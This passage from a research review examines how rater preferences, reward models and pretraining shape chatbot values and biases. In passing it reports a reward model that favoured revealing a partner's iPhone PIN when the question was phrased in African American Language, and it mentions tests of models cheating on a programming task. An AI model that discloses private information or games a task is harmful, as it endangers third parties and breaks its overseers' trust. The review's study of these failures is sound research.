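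Standard reward models don't learn where raters disagree. On MultiPref, Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models scored two answers closer together when raters disagreed about which was better. A Bradley-Terry model did slightly worse than chance, with an AUC of 0.46, even though it predicted individual choices correctly 66 percent of the time. A model that estimated both an average reward and its spread reached an AUC of 0.62 with the same accuracy. So the labels contain some information about disagreement that ordinary training discards.

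### What people say they want

Asking people what they value avoids having to infer it from their choices. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that, of the 229 PRISM participants whose written statements mentioned whether a chatbot should seem human, 131 wanted it to, 76 didn't, and 22 had mixed views. Many requests were also conditional, such as avoiding abusive language unless the user asks for it, and raters can't express conditions like that by choosing between two answers.

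Some requests varied with background. Men were about 12 percentage points less likely than others to ask for friendliness and help, and people with graduate degrees were about 11 points more likely to ask for truthfulness and 11 points less likely to ask for politeness. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale call this analysis exploratory. They used the same responses to choose the background variables and to test them, which makes chance patterns look more convincing than they are.

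People's stated preferences also differ from their choices. Kirk and colleagues found only weak correlations between how important participants said a quality was and the importance they gave it when explaining their choice of model. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 PRISM conversations and found 12 answers with factual claims, nine of which contained an error. In two cases the user had picked the answer with the most mistakes. These users may value truth but not have noticed the mistakes, in which case their labels record what looked true to them.

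### How little demographics predict

If groups differ in what they prefer, knowing a rater's group should help predict their choices. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues tested this in *Beyond Demographics* (2025), using 2,614 people's 147,297 ratings of texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. The researchers trained a Llama model to predict each person's rating from the text alone, from the text plus the person's age, gender, race and education, or from the text plus an ID number for that person.

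For new texts rated by people the model had seen in training, demographics improved predictions a little and the rater's ID number improved them much more. Using both was no better than using the ID number alone. For people the model had never seen, demographics barely improved predictions.

Orlikowski and colleagues found that the small gain for familiar raters was largest for people whose combination of traits nobody else shared. There was no consistent gain for people with common combinations. The model had mostly learned how particular people rate rather than how groups do. If a dataset has only one Black woman in her sixties with a doctorate, that description identifies her as well as an ID number would.

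This is consistent with the group differences in Community Alignment. Suppose 15 percent of younger raters and 21 percent of older ones prefer prose to lists. With enough data, that difference would be statistically significant, but the best guess for any individual in either group would still be lists, so knowing a rater's age would hardly help a developer predict that rater's preference.

However, all the raters were in the United States, and none of the tasks involved choosing between two chatbot answers. The four traits did not include politics, which predicted more of the value-related preferences in Community Alignment than age or gender did. The result is therefore good evidence against guessing people's tastes from their demographics, but weaker evidence that liberals and conservatives want the same advice.

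*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the advice people ask chatbots for. In the study, 550 raters chose between two courses of action in 2,262 dilemmas, with ten raters per dilemma. In one dilemma, a manager whose team fears layoffs asks whether to admit being just as frightened, and 90 percent of the raters' preference was for hiding the fear. Each dilemma tested one of four traits, such as empathy or assertiveness, and the researchers compared how often each group of raters chose the action that showed the trait.

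Raters in different demographic groups had very similar preferences. Raters from the United States, England and elsewhere all chose the empathetic action 42 percent of the time, and men and women never differed by more than 2 points on any trait. The largest gap between age groups was 6 points, with raters under 35 choosing the empathetic action more often than those aged 45 to 54.

But an average over hundreds of dilemmas can hide opposite preferences. If one group favors empathy at work and firmness at home, and another favors the reverse, both could choose empathy 42 percent of the time. The design of the dilemmas also pushes the averages toward the middle. Taubenfeld and colleagues had a language model write some in which the trait was the better choice, some in which it was the worse one, and some that were ambiguous. If raters in every group recognized the better choice in each situation,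 the groups would have similar averages. Comparing groups one dilemma at a time would be a better test. Even then, cultural differences would be hard to detect, because about 93 percent of the ratings came from the United States and England.

### Ratings with no preference behind them

All of these studies assume that a rater who chooses an answer prefers it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this is often false. They draw on the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave nearly random answers when a survey repeated a political question months later. Converse thought these people had no opinion and answered anyway. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

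Ghafouri and colleagues sort ratings into four kinds. A non-attitude contains no information about what the rater values. A rater forms a constructed preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, so it may change with the wording. A measurement artifact comes from the task itself, such as a confusing interface. A genuine preference stays the same over time and across equivalent wordings. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that raters probably have genuine preferences when one answer is clearly better, and worry most about questions of value.

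Some PRISM participants rated the same answer to the same prompt more than once, which makes it possible to test how consistent their ratings are. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which the scores were at least 15 points apart. One person scored a chatbot's friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54. The researchers classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences.

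Those numbers describe only the inconsistent ratings, not all of PRISM. The classification also depends partly on the topic, since Ghafouri and colleagues define non-attitudes as arising where the content gives no basis for a preference, as with a greeting. PRISM's participants also scored several answers side by side, so the same greeting could deserve a 50 beside a warmer one and a 100 beside an error message. Unstable scores therefore don't necessarily mean unstable choices between two answers.

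The second test used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. For three pairs of prompts that meant the same thing in different words, 16.7 percent of the ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated one version of a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and the other version 0.

The less consistent half of the raters scored prompts about 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half, so such errors don't cancel out as random errors mostly would. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6 percent of prompts. Raters' demographics, ideology and psychological traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer couldn't avoid the problem by recruiting different kinds of people.

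It isn't clear that the new verdicts are better. A rater who scores almost every dangerous-sounding prompt near 100 will look very consistent, because the scores have little room to differ. Removing inconsistent raters could therefore favor strict raters over careful ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether this kind of filtering improves reward models. They also considered whether inattention explained the inconsistencies, and report that inconsistencies persisted among raters who passed attention checks.

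Pure noise can't explain the large effects in the audits, because it pulls win rates toward 50 percent. If raters truly prefer lists 73 percent of the time but answer one comparison in five by tossing a coin, lists win

$$0.8 \times 0.73 + 0.2 \times 0.5 \approx 0.68$$

of the comparisons. Coin tosses would hide part of a preference without creating one. Constructed preferences are different, because if the same wording prompts the same reaction in many raters, the data will show a systematic effect that would disappear with other wording.

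Consistency is also limited evidence of a rater's values. A rater who always chooses the longer answer out of habit would pass a repeat test. So would one who always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another who always takes it to mean supportive. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that these two disagree because they read the instruction differently, so a developer should clarify the instruction before concluding that they hold different values.

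One of their proposed checks comes closer to isolating values by testing whether a rater takes the same side on different questions that involve the same value. For the user with aging parents, a researcher could pair advice that puts the family first with advice that puts the user's own plans first, then do the same for questions about marriage, money and where to spend a holiday. Each kind of advice would appear half the time as a list and half the time as prose. A rater who kept choosing the family-centered advice in both formats would probably be expressing a value. If the rater kept choosing the lists instead, that would show a preference for the layout.

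## Tests of the reward models trained on these data

Researchers can test a reward model in the same way, and much more easily than they can test people, because they can score as many versions of an answer as they like. They can test for style preferences by changing an answer's style but not its content, and for value preferences by changing the position it takes but not its style. They can also keep the answer the same and change the prompt.

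### Changing the style and keeping the content

Changing only the style of a text is hard, because a language model asked to turn prose into a list may also fix a clumsy sentence. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, dealt with this by rewriting twice. A language model first added a feature, such as list formatting, and then rewrote the result to remove the feature. They compared the two rewrites, so any general polish appeared in both. They did this for length, structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness, and had three people judge each of 100 pairs per feature.

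Four reward models and three chatbots acting as judges disagreed with the majority of the three people in 39.4 percent of pairs. The reward models disagreed least on structure, about 15 percent of the time, and most on jargon and vagueness, more than half the time.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the cause in Skywork, the preference data collection behind all four reward models. When only one answer in a pair was structured, raters had chosen it 65.5 percent of the time. The tested models chose the structured rewrite 89.5 percent of the time. This looks like exaggeration, but it needn't be. If lists win 65.5 percent of comparisons, the Bradley-Terry formula gives them a reward advantage of

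$$\ln\frac{0.655}{0.345} \approx 0.64$$

and a model that adds 0.64 to every list will rank the list first every time the answers are otherwise equal. Counting wins shows the direction of a preference but not its strength.

Jargon is a better example of a model learning to reward something people don't want. Raters had chosen the answer with more jargon only 54.4 percent of the time, and the people who compared the controlled rewrites often rejected the version with more jargon when the reward models didn't. Perhaps the original answers with more jargon also showed more expertise, and the models learned to reward the jargon when raters were choosing the expertise.

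In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school math problems, using correct solutions of about 171 words and padded versions of about 477. The oldest model scored the padded versions higher. Several newer models, trained on data curated to remove that bias, penalized padding and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it was introduced with "I'm not entirely sure," so if hedging expresses humility, these models penalize humility even when it is warranted.

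Fein and colleagues reduced the effects of length and hedging by removing a single direction from the reward model's internal representation. This method didn't work for flattery or a preference for particular language models' writing. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that correcting one style preference can push a chatbot toward another, and proves that standard benchmarks can't reliably detect this.

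### Dialect

A preference for professional-sounding answers can disadvantage people who speak a different dialect. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) took 1,843 comparisons from RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models, and used rule-based software to translate the prompts and answers from White Mainstream English into African American Language. All 17 reward models they tested identified the chosen answer less often after translation. The drop averaged 4 points and was statistically significant for 12 of the models. One model preferred a refusal when a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN in mainstream English, but preferred the answer that gave the PIN when the question read "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

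All 17 models also gave higher scores to the mainstream version of an answer, even when the prompt was in African American Language. But speakers of the dialect had rated texts from one of the translation tools only about 3 out of 5 for naturalness, so awkward writing may partly explain the lower scores. On 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, six models favored mainstream English, nine favored African American Language and two favored neither. Those texts came mostly from social media and had no prompts, so they are a poor match for chatbot answers. The evidence that reward models work less well on translated text is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they penalize the dialect as people write it.

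Mire and colleagues suggest that the drop in accuracy comes partly from how rarely the dialect appears in preference datasets. Raters who never saw the dialect could have produced this result without disliking it. The dialect's speakers don't necessarily want answers in it, either. In a study that Mire and colleagues cite, speakers rated a chatbot that used the dialect less trustworthy than one that didn't.

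Another test keeps the answer identical and changes only who is asking. According to *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026), a widely used reward model scored the same answer higher when the prompt described a white or male person. This alone should hardly affect a chatbot, because a bonus given to every answer to a prompt cancels out. However, the model also scored answers higher when they were tailored to the version of the prompt it was scoring, which does reward a chatbot for treating the people described in the two versions differently.

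### Changing the values

*EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) varied values and style in the same test. The values come from the World Values Survey, which also supplied the two scales Zhang and colleagues used to compare people with chatbots. For each of 24 questions from PRISM, GPT-4o wrote two answers that implied opposite positions on a survey item without mentioning it. GPT-4o then rewrote the answers to be long or short, easy or hard to read, confident or unsure, and warm or cold.

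Ghate and colleagues also created 288 imaginary users by combining 18 sets of values from real survey respondents with 16 sets of style preferences. Crossing users, questions and styles produced 165,888 comparisons. In each one, two trained reward models and four chatbots acting as judges had to pick the answer that the user would prefer.

When given no information about the user, all six models leaned toward secular answers and, less strongly, toward self-expression. They favored answers in which God matters little, national pride is low and authority deserves no extra respect, but they differed on abortion, homosexuality and whether to trust other people. Most also preferred long, cold and difficult answers.

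Describing the user helped. The figures are for the best-performing models, and guessing would give 50 percent.

| Information about the user | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| Full profile of values and style preferences | about 75% |
| Only the relevant values and style preferences | over 99% |

The full profile contained about 200 statements about values, but only a few were relevant to any one question. The models could evidently recognize a value in an answer but had trouble finding the relevant part of the profile. The last figure is high partly because Ghate and colleagues kept only answers that GPT-4.1 matched perfectly when given the relevant information.

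In some comparisons, one answer fit the user's values and the other fit the user's style preferences, and nothing indicated which should take priority. On average, the models chose the answer that fit the style preferences about two thirds of the time, 32.8 percentage points more often than the one that fit the values. For one of the trained reward models, based on Alibaba's Qwen, the gap was 46.6 points. The profiles had far more statements about values than about style, but the models still favored style when Ghate and colleagues used four of each.

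This may be because style is easier to detect, not because the models give it more weight. A difference in length is obvious, whereas an answer that didn't fit a user's view of abortion was sometimes just more neutral. Both explanations can lead to the same result in training, though, because training can attribute most of raters' choices to the feature that a model represents more strongly.

*EVALUESTEER* compares reward models with invented users. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared them with the answers of real survey respondents. Elle had seven reward models score every answer option for 493 questions from the Pew Research Center and turned the scores into shares:

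$$P(c) = \frac{e^{r(c)}}{\sum_k e^{r(k)}}$$

Here r(c) is the reward for option c, and the sum covers all the options. Elle then measured how close these shares were to the actual answers of 60 demographic groups.

The seven models had largely similar rankings of which groups they were closest to, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. They were closest to people from the American South and people with less formal education, and further from some religious groups and people with more extreme political views. Telling a model which group to answer for barely helped.

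A secular lean and a resemblance to Southerners can coexist, because a model can be close to a group without sharing its opinions. If a reward model splits 50 to 50 on a yes-or-no question, it is 5 points away from a group that splits 55 to 45, and 40 points away from one that splits 90 to 10. Divided groups will therefore look well represented by a model that favors neither answer. This could also explain why the politically extreme groups ranked low. Elle's models were also older than those in *EVALUESTEER*, so the two studies don't necessarily conflict.

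### Scoring every one-word answer

All of these tests depend on someone choosing which answers to compare. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, avoided this by using ten open reward models to score every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes, and each vocabulary had either about 128,000 or about 256,000 of them.

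Two models from the same developer ranked different words highest. The one built on Google's Gemma put versions of "love" at the top, while the one built on Meta's Llama put "freedom" first, with "opportunity" and "discovery" also ranking high.

Both models gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals." Christian and colleagues suggest that these words appear disproportionately in unsafe or rejected answers. If so, raters who rejected bigoted answers may have taught the models to score the groups' names low, which is nearly the opposite of what those raters valued.

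Christian and colleagues compared the models' rankings with those from EloEverything, a website where 12,515 visitors had made 1.8 million choices between things, people and concepts from Wikipedia. The average rank correlation between people and models was 0.29, meaning they put two items in the same order about 64 percent of the time. Any two models did so about 78 percent of the time. Visitors ranked "Black people" around 203rd of more than 7,000 items, while the models ranked it 6,591st on average. The site's visitors aren't a representative sample, and people don't use chatbots to rank everything in the world, but it is hard to attribute a gap that large to either problem.

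A reward model's scores for one-word answers may not predict its scores for longer ones. A model that scores "freedom" above "love" might still prefer good advice about caring for one's parents. The models also tended to favor common words, even after the researchers accounted for how positive the words were. Reward models aren't supposed to learn word frequency from raters, so this was an early sign that something was carrying over from pretraining.

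### Before and after preference training

Comparing a reward model before and after training on a dataset gives a better idea of what the dataset contributed. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) did this in *SEAL* with two older models from the open-source project OpenAssistant. Both were trained on the same three datasets, but only one was also trained on HH-RLHF. GPT-4 Turbo marked which of 19 features each answer had, and the researchers used a regression to estimate how many points each feature added to the reward.

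| Feature | Without HH-RLHF | With HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | −0.85 | +2.09 |
| Eloquence | +1.40 | +0.81 |

Training on HH-RLHF therefore made the model reward harmlessness, as Anthropic intended, and weakened its existing preference for eloquence. Someone who tested only the finished model might have attributed that preference to HH-RLHF's raters.

The model trained on HH-RLHF still disagreed with the raters on 26 percent of the pairs. On pairs where both models disagreed with the raters, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the raters only 34 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent where both models agreed with them. Some of the disputed labels may be noisy, or the raters may have understood helpfulness and harmlessness differently. When Revel and colleagues used a language model to change the tone of some answers without changing their meaning, agreement with the raters fell by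 another 3 points.

Training can also produce a political lean without any political preferences in the data. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models to score true statements above false ones. They used three sizes of Pythia, an open model, and four datasets of facts, from which they removed the little political content they found. They tested the models on 13,855 topic-matched pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements.

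In 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model size, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average, and larger models usually leaned further left. The lean varied by topic, with left-leaning statements scoring higher on labor unions and renewable energy and right-leaning ones on taxes. Three ordinary reward models trained on preference data also leaned left.

Fulay and colleagues checked whether true statements and left-leaning ones shared a style, such as using fewer negations. A simple model given only short word sequences showed the same lean on one of the four datasets but not clearly on the others. GPT-3.5 wrote the political statements and may have made the left-leaning ones more persuasive. Fulay and colleagues left the cause open, but no rater's politics went into these labels, so a left-leaning reward model isn't good evidence of left-leaning raters.

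### Values inherited from the base model

A reward model usually starts as a copy of a pretrained language model, called its base model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) argue that the reward model inherits values from pretraining along with everything else the base model learned. This is the main alternative to the idea that a reward model's values come from its raters.

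The study uses two categories from psychology. Agency covers the pursuit of individual goals, with words such as "freedom," "success" and "ability," while communion covers relationships with others, with words such as "love," "family" and "friendship." Answer A, which treats the job offer as a career decision, roughly fits agency, and Answer B, which starts with the parents, roughly fits communion.

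Christian and colleagues tested ten leading open reward models with 54 versions of the question about the greatest or worst thing ever. For the greatest thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for the worst thing. The difference was moderate and only relative. The ten answers that Llama-based models scored highest still included, on average, more communion words (3.7) than agency words (2.3). The top ten for Gemma-based models included an average of five communion words and no agency words.

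The same difference appeared in the base models' own word probabilities. To measure it, Christian and colleagues used the idea behind DPO that the log of the ratio between two models' probabilities acts as a reward. A plain log ratio can be huge for junk words that neither model would ever say, so they weighted it by the average of the two probabilities:

$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)(\ln q - \ln p)$$

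Here p is a word's probability in Gemma and q is its probability in Llama. If "freedom" has a probability of 0.1 in Gemma and 0.6 in Llama, its score is 0.35 × 1.79, or about 0.63. A junk word with probabilities of one in a trillion and one in a billion has a larger log ratio, but its score is almost zero. In all 21 comparisons between a Llama model and a Gemma model, "freedom" scored higher than "love."

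Most of these tests used versions of Llama and Gemma that Meta and Google had already trained to follow instructions, and supervised fine-tuning can itself change a model's values. But the difference in word probabilities also appeared in the versions that had only been pretrained, so it must have begun in pretraining.

Christian and colleagues then trained reward models from small versions of Llama and Gemma, using identical preference data and settings. With Skywork's 77,000 pairs, the gap between the Llama and Gemma models narrowed early in training but stopped closing about a third of the way through. They also trained on varying numbers of pairs from a larger collection and added a third base model, Qwen.

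| Base models compared | Preference pairs | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and Gemma | 77,000 | Smaller, but still there |
| Llama and Gemma | about 100,000 or more | Largely overcome |
| Qwen and either of the others | about 100,000 | Still there |
| Llama and Gemma, trained by another group | over 630,000 | Still large |

The models in the last row came from a method designed to preserve much of the base model, which may explain why so much data didn't help. The figure of 100,000 comes from models with two to three billion parameters and from datasets that weren't built to compare agency with communion, so it isn't a general rule. A much smaller set of pairs that contrasted the two directly might work better.

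### What a reward model's bias says about its raters

If two reward models trained on the same labels end up with different values, the raters can't be the reason for the difference. But the raters may still have influenced both models, and comparing each model before and after training can show how.

Suppose a scale runs from communion at −1 to agency at +1. Gemma starts at −1 and Llama at +1. After training on the same labels, Gemma is at −0.4 and Llama at +0.6. Someone who tested only the Gemma model would conclude that the raters favored communion. But if training moves each model the same fraction k of the way toward a point t that the labels favor, then

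$$-1 + k(t+1) = -0.4, \qquad 1 + k(t-1) = 0.6$$

The solution is k = 0.5 and t = 0.2, so the labels slightly favored agency. Real training won't be this tidy, but how a model's preferences change during training is better evidence about the labels than its final preferences. In the Skywork experiment, training raised the Gemma model's scores for agency words and the Llama model's scores for communion words, as one would expect if the labels favored a balance between the two models' starting preferences.

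Even this shows only what the labels taught. As in the example with lists and individual framing, that isn't always what the raters valued.

A bias that many reward models share doesn't have to come from raters either. All six models in *EVALUESTEER* leaned secular, although they came from several developers. Their raters might have had similar views, but the models were probably also pretrained on much of the same text. Zhang and colleagues found that chatbots rarely produce traditional answers unless someone asks for variety, so many raters would have had little chance to correct a secular lean.

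A neutral reward model doesn't prove that its raters were neutral. If the base model leans toward communion and the raters lean equally far toward agency, the two leanings can cancel out in the reward model, so an auditor who wants to know what the raters rewarded should start with their labels.

Testing the reward model is the better way to predict what a chatbot will learn, because the reward model's scores determine which answers PPO makes more likely, wherever its biases came from. The source of a bias matters when a developer tries to fix it. Recruiting different raters could help if the old ones had unusual taste, but if the bias came from the base model, the developer may need a different base model or comparisons that target the bias.

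## Training experiments on whether models adopt the values

A reward model's scores help predict what a chatbot will learn, but the outcome also depends on the training prompts, the algorithm and the chatbot's initial behavior. A more direct test is to train a chatbot on preference data and measure its values before and after. An even better test is to train two copies of one model on the same answers with different labels, because any consistent difference between the copies must come from the labels.

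### How far two standard datasets move a model

Bhatia and colleagues infer a model's values from its stances, and they tracked those stances during supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization. Their test has 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration, abortion and the death penalty. To create them, GPT-4o rewrote prompts from PRISM as questions and screened out those whose answers don't depend on values.

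The model answers each question five times, and GPT-4o estimates the probability that each answer supports the topic, opposes it or stays neutral. Averaging these estimates over all the answers on a topic T gives the model's value on that topic. The drift for a stance s is the change during training:

$$v(T)_s = \text{average of } p(s \mid \text{answer}), \qquad \text{drift} = v_{\text{after}}(T)_s - v_{\text{before}}(T)_s$$

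If support for immigration rises from 0.30 to 0.50, the drift is +0.20. Two of the researchers checked 100 of GPT-4o's classifications and found 92 percent agreement.

In the study, pretrained Llama and Qwen models of three to eight billion parameters each went through supervised fine-tuning on one of two datasets. WildChat contains real conversations between users and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, while Alpaca contains instructions and answers written by an older OpenAI model. With WildChat, the smaller Llama model's neutral share on immigration rose by 0.38, nearly reaching its peak within the first 9 percent of training. With Alpaca, the neutral share hardly changed, but support for immigration rose by 0.15.

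These shifts match the training data, in which about 72 percent of WildChat's examples on the test's topics were neutral and 67 percent of Alpaca's were supportive. Nobody assembled either dataset to teach views on immigration. Bhatia and colleagues examined 500 of WildChat's neutral examples and found that 62 percent were refusals of some kind, while only 38 percent gave a balanced answer. The model trained on WildChat had therefore picked up its neutral stance largely from GPT-3.5's refusals.

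The researchers then trained these models further on about 61,000 pairs from UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF, using PPO, DPO and SimPO. SimPO is a variant of DPO that doesn't use the starting model as a reference and only requires the chosen answer to be more likely than the rejected one by a fixed margin. They conclude that preference optimization caused little or no drift, though their figures for UltraFeedback are less clear-cut.

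| Topic | Stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | Support | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| | Neutral | −0.05 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| | Oppose | +0.01 | +0.06 | 0.00 |
| Immigration | Support | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| | Neutral | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| | Oppose | 0.00 | +0.10 | −0.01 |
| Climate action | Support | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |
| | Neutral | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.24 |
| | Oppose | −0.01 | +0.10 | −0.03 |

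Support for climate action rose by 0.20 under PPO and 0.27 under SimPO. SimPO also raised support for immigration by 0.18. That is more than the 0.15 drift from Alpaca, which Bhatia and colleagues count as evidence that supervised fine-tuning shapes values. These drifts are small only compared with the 0.38 from WildChat.

Neutral answers also became less common in all nine combinations of topic and algorithm. Bhatia and colleagues don't explain this, but many of a WildChat model's neutral answers are probably refusals, and UltraFeedback's labels reward following instructions. Training the model to answer instead of refusing would also train it to take a side. On climate and immigration, PPO and SimPO turned neutral answers into support, while DPO mostly turned them into opposition, so the labels alone can't have determined which side the model took.

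### The value gap

Bhatia and colleagues think standard preference data change stances so little because the chosen and rejected answers usually take nearly the same position. They call the difference the value gap and measure it as the distance between the two answers' stance probabilities:

$$\text{gap} = \sqrt{\sum_{s} \left(p_s^{\text{chosen}} - p_s^{\text{rejected}}\right)^2}$$

The sum covers support, neutral and oppose. The gap is 0 when two answers have the same stance and about 1.41 when one fully supports the topic and the other fully opposes it. In both datasets, most pairs had a gap close to 0 and differed mainly in length, tone or writing style.

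A small typical gap between chosen and rejected answers can still have a large effect. Suppose only 5 percent of pairs contain one answer for a policy and one against, and raters choose the supportive answer in 60 percent of those. Overall, chosen answers would support the policy just one percentage point more often than rejected ones. A reward model that learned the pattern would still score supportive answers higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With β at 0.1, preference optimization could turn that into odds of about 58 to 1 in favor of support. The effect depends on whether these pairs lean the same way and whether there are enough of them for the model to learn from.

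The measure also misses differences in topic emphasis. The two answers to the user with aging parents could have a value gap close to 0 because neither takes a stance, even though they reflect different views of what the user should care about. So the finding that most pairs differ in style rather than values applies only to values expressed as a stance.

To test their explanation, Bhatia and colleagues made a dataset with a wide gap in stance between the chosen and rejected answers. They took 9,453 prompts on the 11 topics, drawn from UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, and had a large Qwen model write two answers to each, one supporting a given value and one opposing it. The supportive answer was always chosen in one version of the dataset and always rejected in the other. The answers were identical in both versions, so only the labels could explain a difference between the trained models. The table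 gives the change in the favored stance for the smaller Llama model after fine-tuning on WildChat.

| Topic | Stance the labels favored | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | Support | −0.01 | +0.84 | +0.43 |
| Abortion | Oppose | +0.01 | +0.90 | 0.00 |
| Immigration | Support | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| Immigration | Oppose | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| Climate action | Support | +0.05 | +0.44 | +0.24 |
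| Climate action | Oppose | +0.04 | +0.57 | +0.02 |

Under DPO, labels alone can turn a mostly neutral model into an advocate for either side. Bhatia and colleagues add that DPO strengthens a stance the model already leans toward more easily than it teaches the opposite one. This held for their smaller Qwen model, where support for immigration could rise by 0.56 but opposition by only 0.16, though not for the Llama model on abortion or climate action.

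PPO barely changed this model's stances, which the researchers attribute to the penalty for moving away from the starting model. When they weakened the penalty, the stances moved further. But in another of their trained models, PPO raised opposition to climate action by 0.42 and opposition to progressive economic policies by 0.54. For DPO, a smaller β reduced the drift, although the formula for the optimal result predicts that it would increase the drift. Their training may have stopped well short of that optimum.

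Unlike real preference datasets, the artificial one contains only prompts on contested topics, each with two answers that take opposite sides, and its labels are always consistent. The experiment therefore shows that preference labels can change a model's stances, but not how much contrast between the answers or consistency in the labels is needed.

### Mixed opinions and inherited ones

Real raters disagree, so a dataset usually rewards both sides of a question to some extent. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied the share of training examples that favored each side. They started with American survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different answers. They reworded each training question in 25 ways and built 11 training sets, in which the first group's answers made up from 0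 to 100 percent of the examples.

Three base models of seven or eight billion parameters learned from these sets. All of them had supervised fine-tuning, in some cases followed by DPO, GRPO or both. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to a prompt and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. Liu and colleagues then counted how often each model's answers matched each group's majority:

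$$\text{agreement} = \frac{n_1}{n_1 + n_2}$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of questions on which the model sided with the first and the second group. If 70 percent of the training examples give Democratic answers and the model's agreement with Democrats is 0.85, training has amplified the imbalance.

Every training sequence amplified the imbalance when the test reworded the training questions. On questions that training hadn't covered, the models still shifted toward the group with more examples, but less strongly, and the shift leveled off once a group supplied more than about 70 percent of the examples. Letting the models reason before answering removed most of the amplification, but they still favored the group with more examples. The examples were majority answers from surveys rather than raters' choices, so the experiment shows how a model responds to an uneven mixture of opinions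 but doesn't measure how uneven real preference data are.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether training on a balanced mixture of examples from the two parties could undo a model's existing lean toward one of them. A second round of supervised fine-tuning brought the models back to roughly equal agreement with both parties. DPO left them close to where they had started, and undoing a strong lean took a clear majority of examples from the other party. A developer who balances the preference data can therefore still end up with an unbalanced chatbot if the model already leaned one way, whether from fine-tuning or from the base model.

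Supervised fine-tuning may matter as much in commercial chatbots. *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties*, a 2026 research update from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, compared the finished Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, which had also had reinforcement learning, with pretrained versions that the team had given only Google's supervised fine-tuning. The fine-tuned versions and the finished models scored similarly on refusing harmful requests, alignment dilemmas, cheating in a programming task and their responses to 50,000 real user prompts.

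The team warns against applying the finding to other companies' models or to future versions of Gemini. Readers noted that the update doesn't report how the models behaved before fine-tuning, so pretraining could account for much of the result. One reader suggested that Google's reinforcement learning for safety may be weak. The tests also concern safety rather than, say, how the model weighs a career against a family.

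Even if most of a model's values come from supervised fine-tuning, raters may still have shaped some of them, because the fine-tuning examples are often written by another model that may already have learned from raters' choices. Liu and colleagues found that smaller models trained on a larger model's answers picked up its group leanings, even when they came from other model families and the training material contained no opinion questions. So a preference that raters expressed about one chatbot could reach a second chatbot by imitation, without appearing in the second one's preference data.

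Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, a follow-up from the same team, reports that deleting the fine-tuning examples that display an unwanted trait is often surprisingly ineffective at keeping a model from inheriting it. The team studied traits including expressing negative emotions and getting the date wrong.

### Models trained on different groups' ratings

Unlike the experiments above, *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it matters who the raters are. The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany and had each rate five answers for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotyping and helpfulness. All the prompts were about gender. An uncensored model wrote the answers, sometimes under instructions to respond as an empathetic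 person, a Republican voter or a believer in patriarchy. All the raters were given answers from the same pool of 1,761, so differences between groups couldn't come from asking about different things.

Some groups rated differently. Men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18 percent lower than women's. For emotional awareness, conservatives' odds of giving a higher rating were 27 percent higher than liberals', and Black raters' odds were 44 percent higher than White raters'. Differences in odds are larger than the corresponding differences in how often people give a rating. For example, if women called an answer toxic 40 percent of the time, 18 percent lower odds would mean that men did so about 35 percent of the time.

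Ali and colleagues then used DPO to train seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on equal numbers of ratings from each group. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' answers for toxicity, on a continuous scale from 0 to 1, and for emotional awareness, as either 0 or 1.

| Ratings compared | Trait measured | Average difference |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal minus conservative | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
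| White minus Black | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
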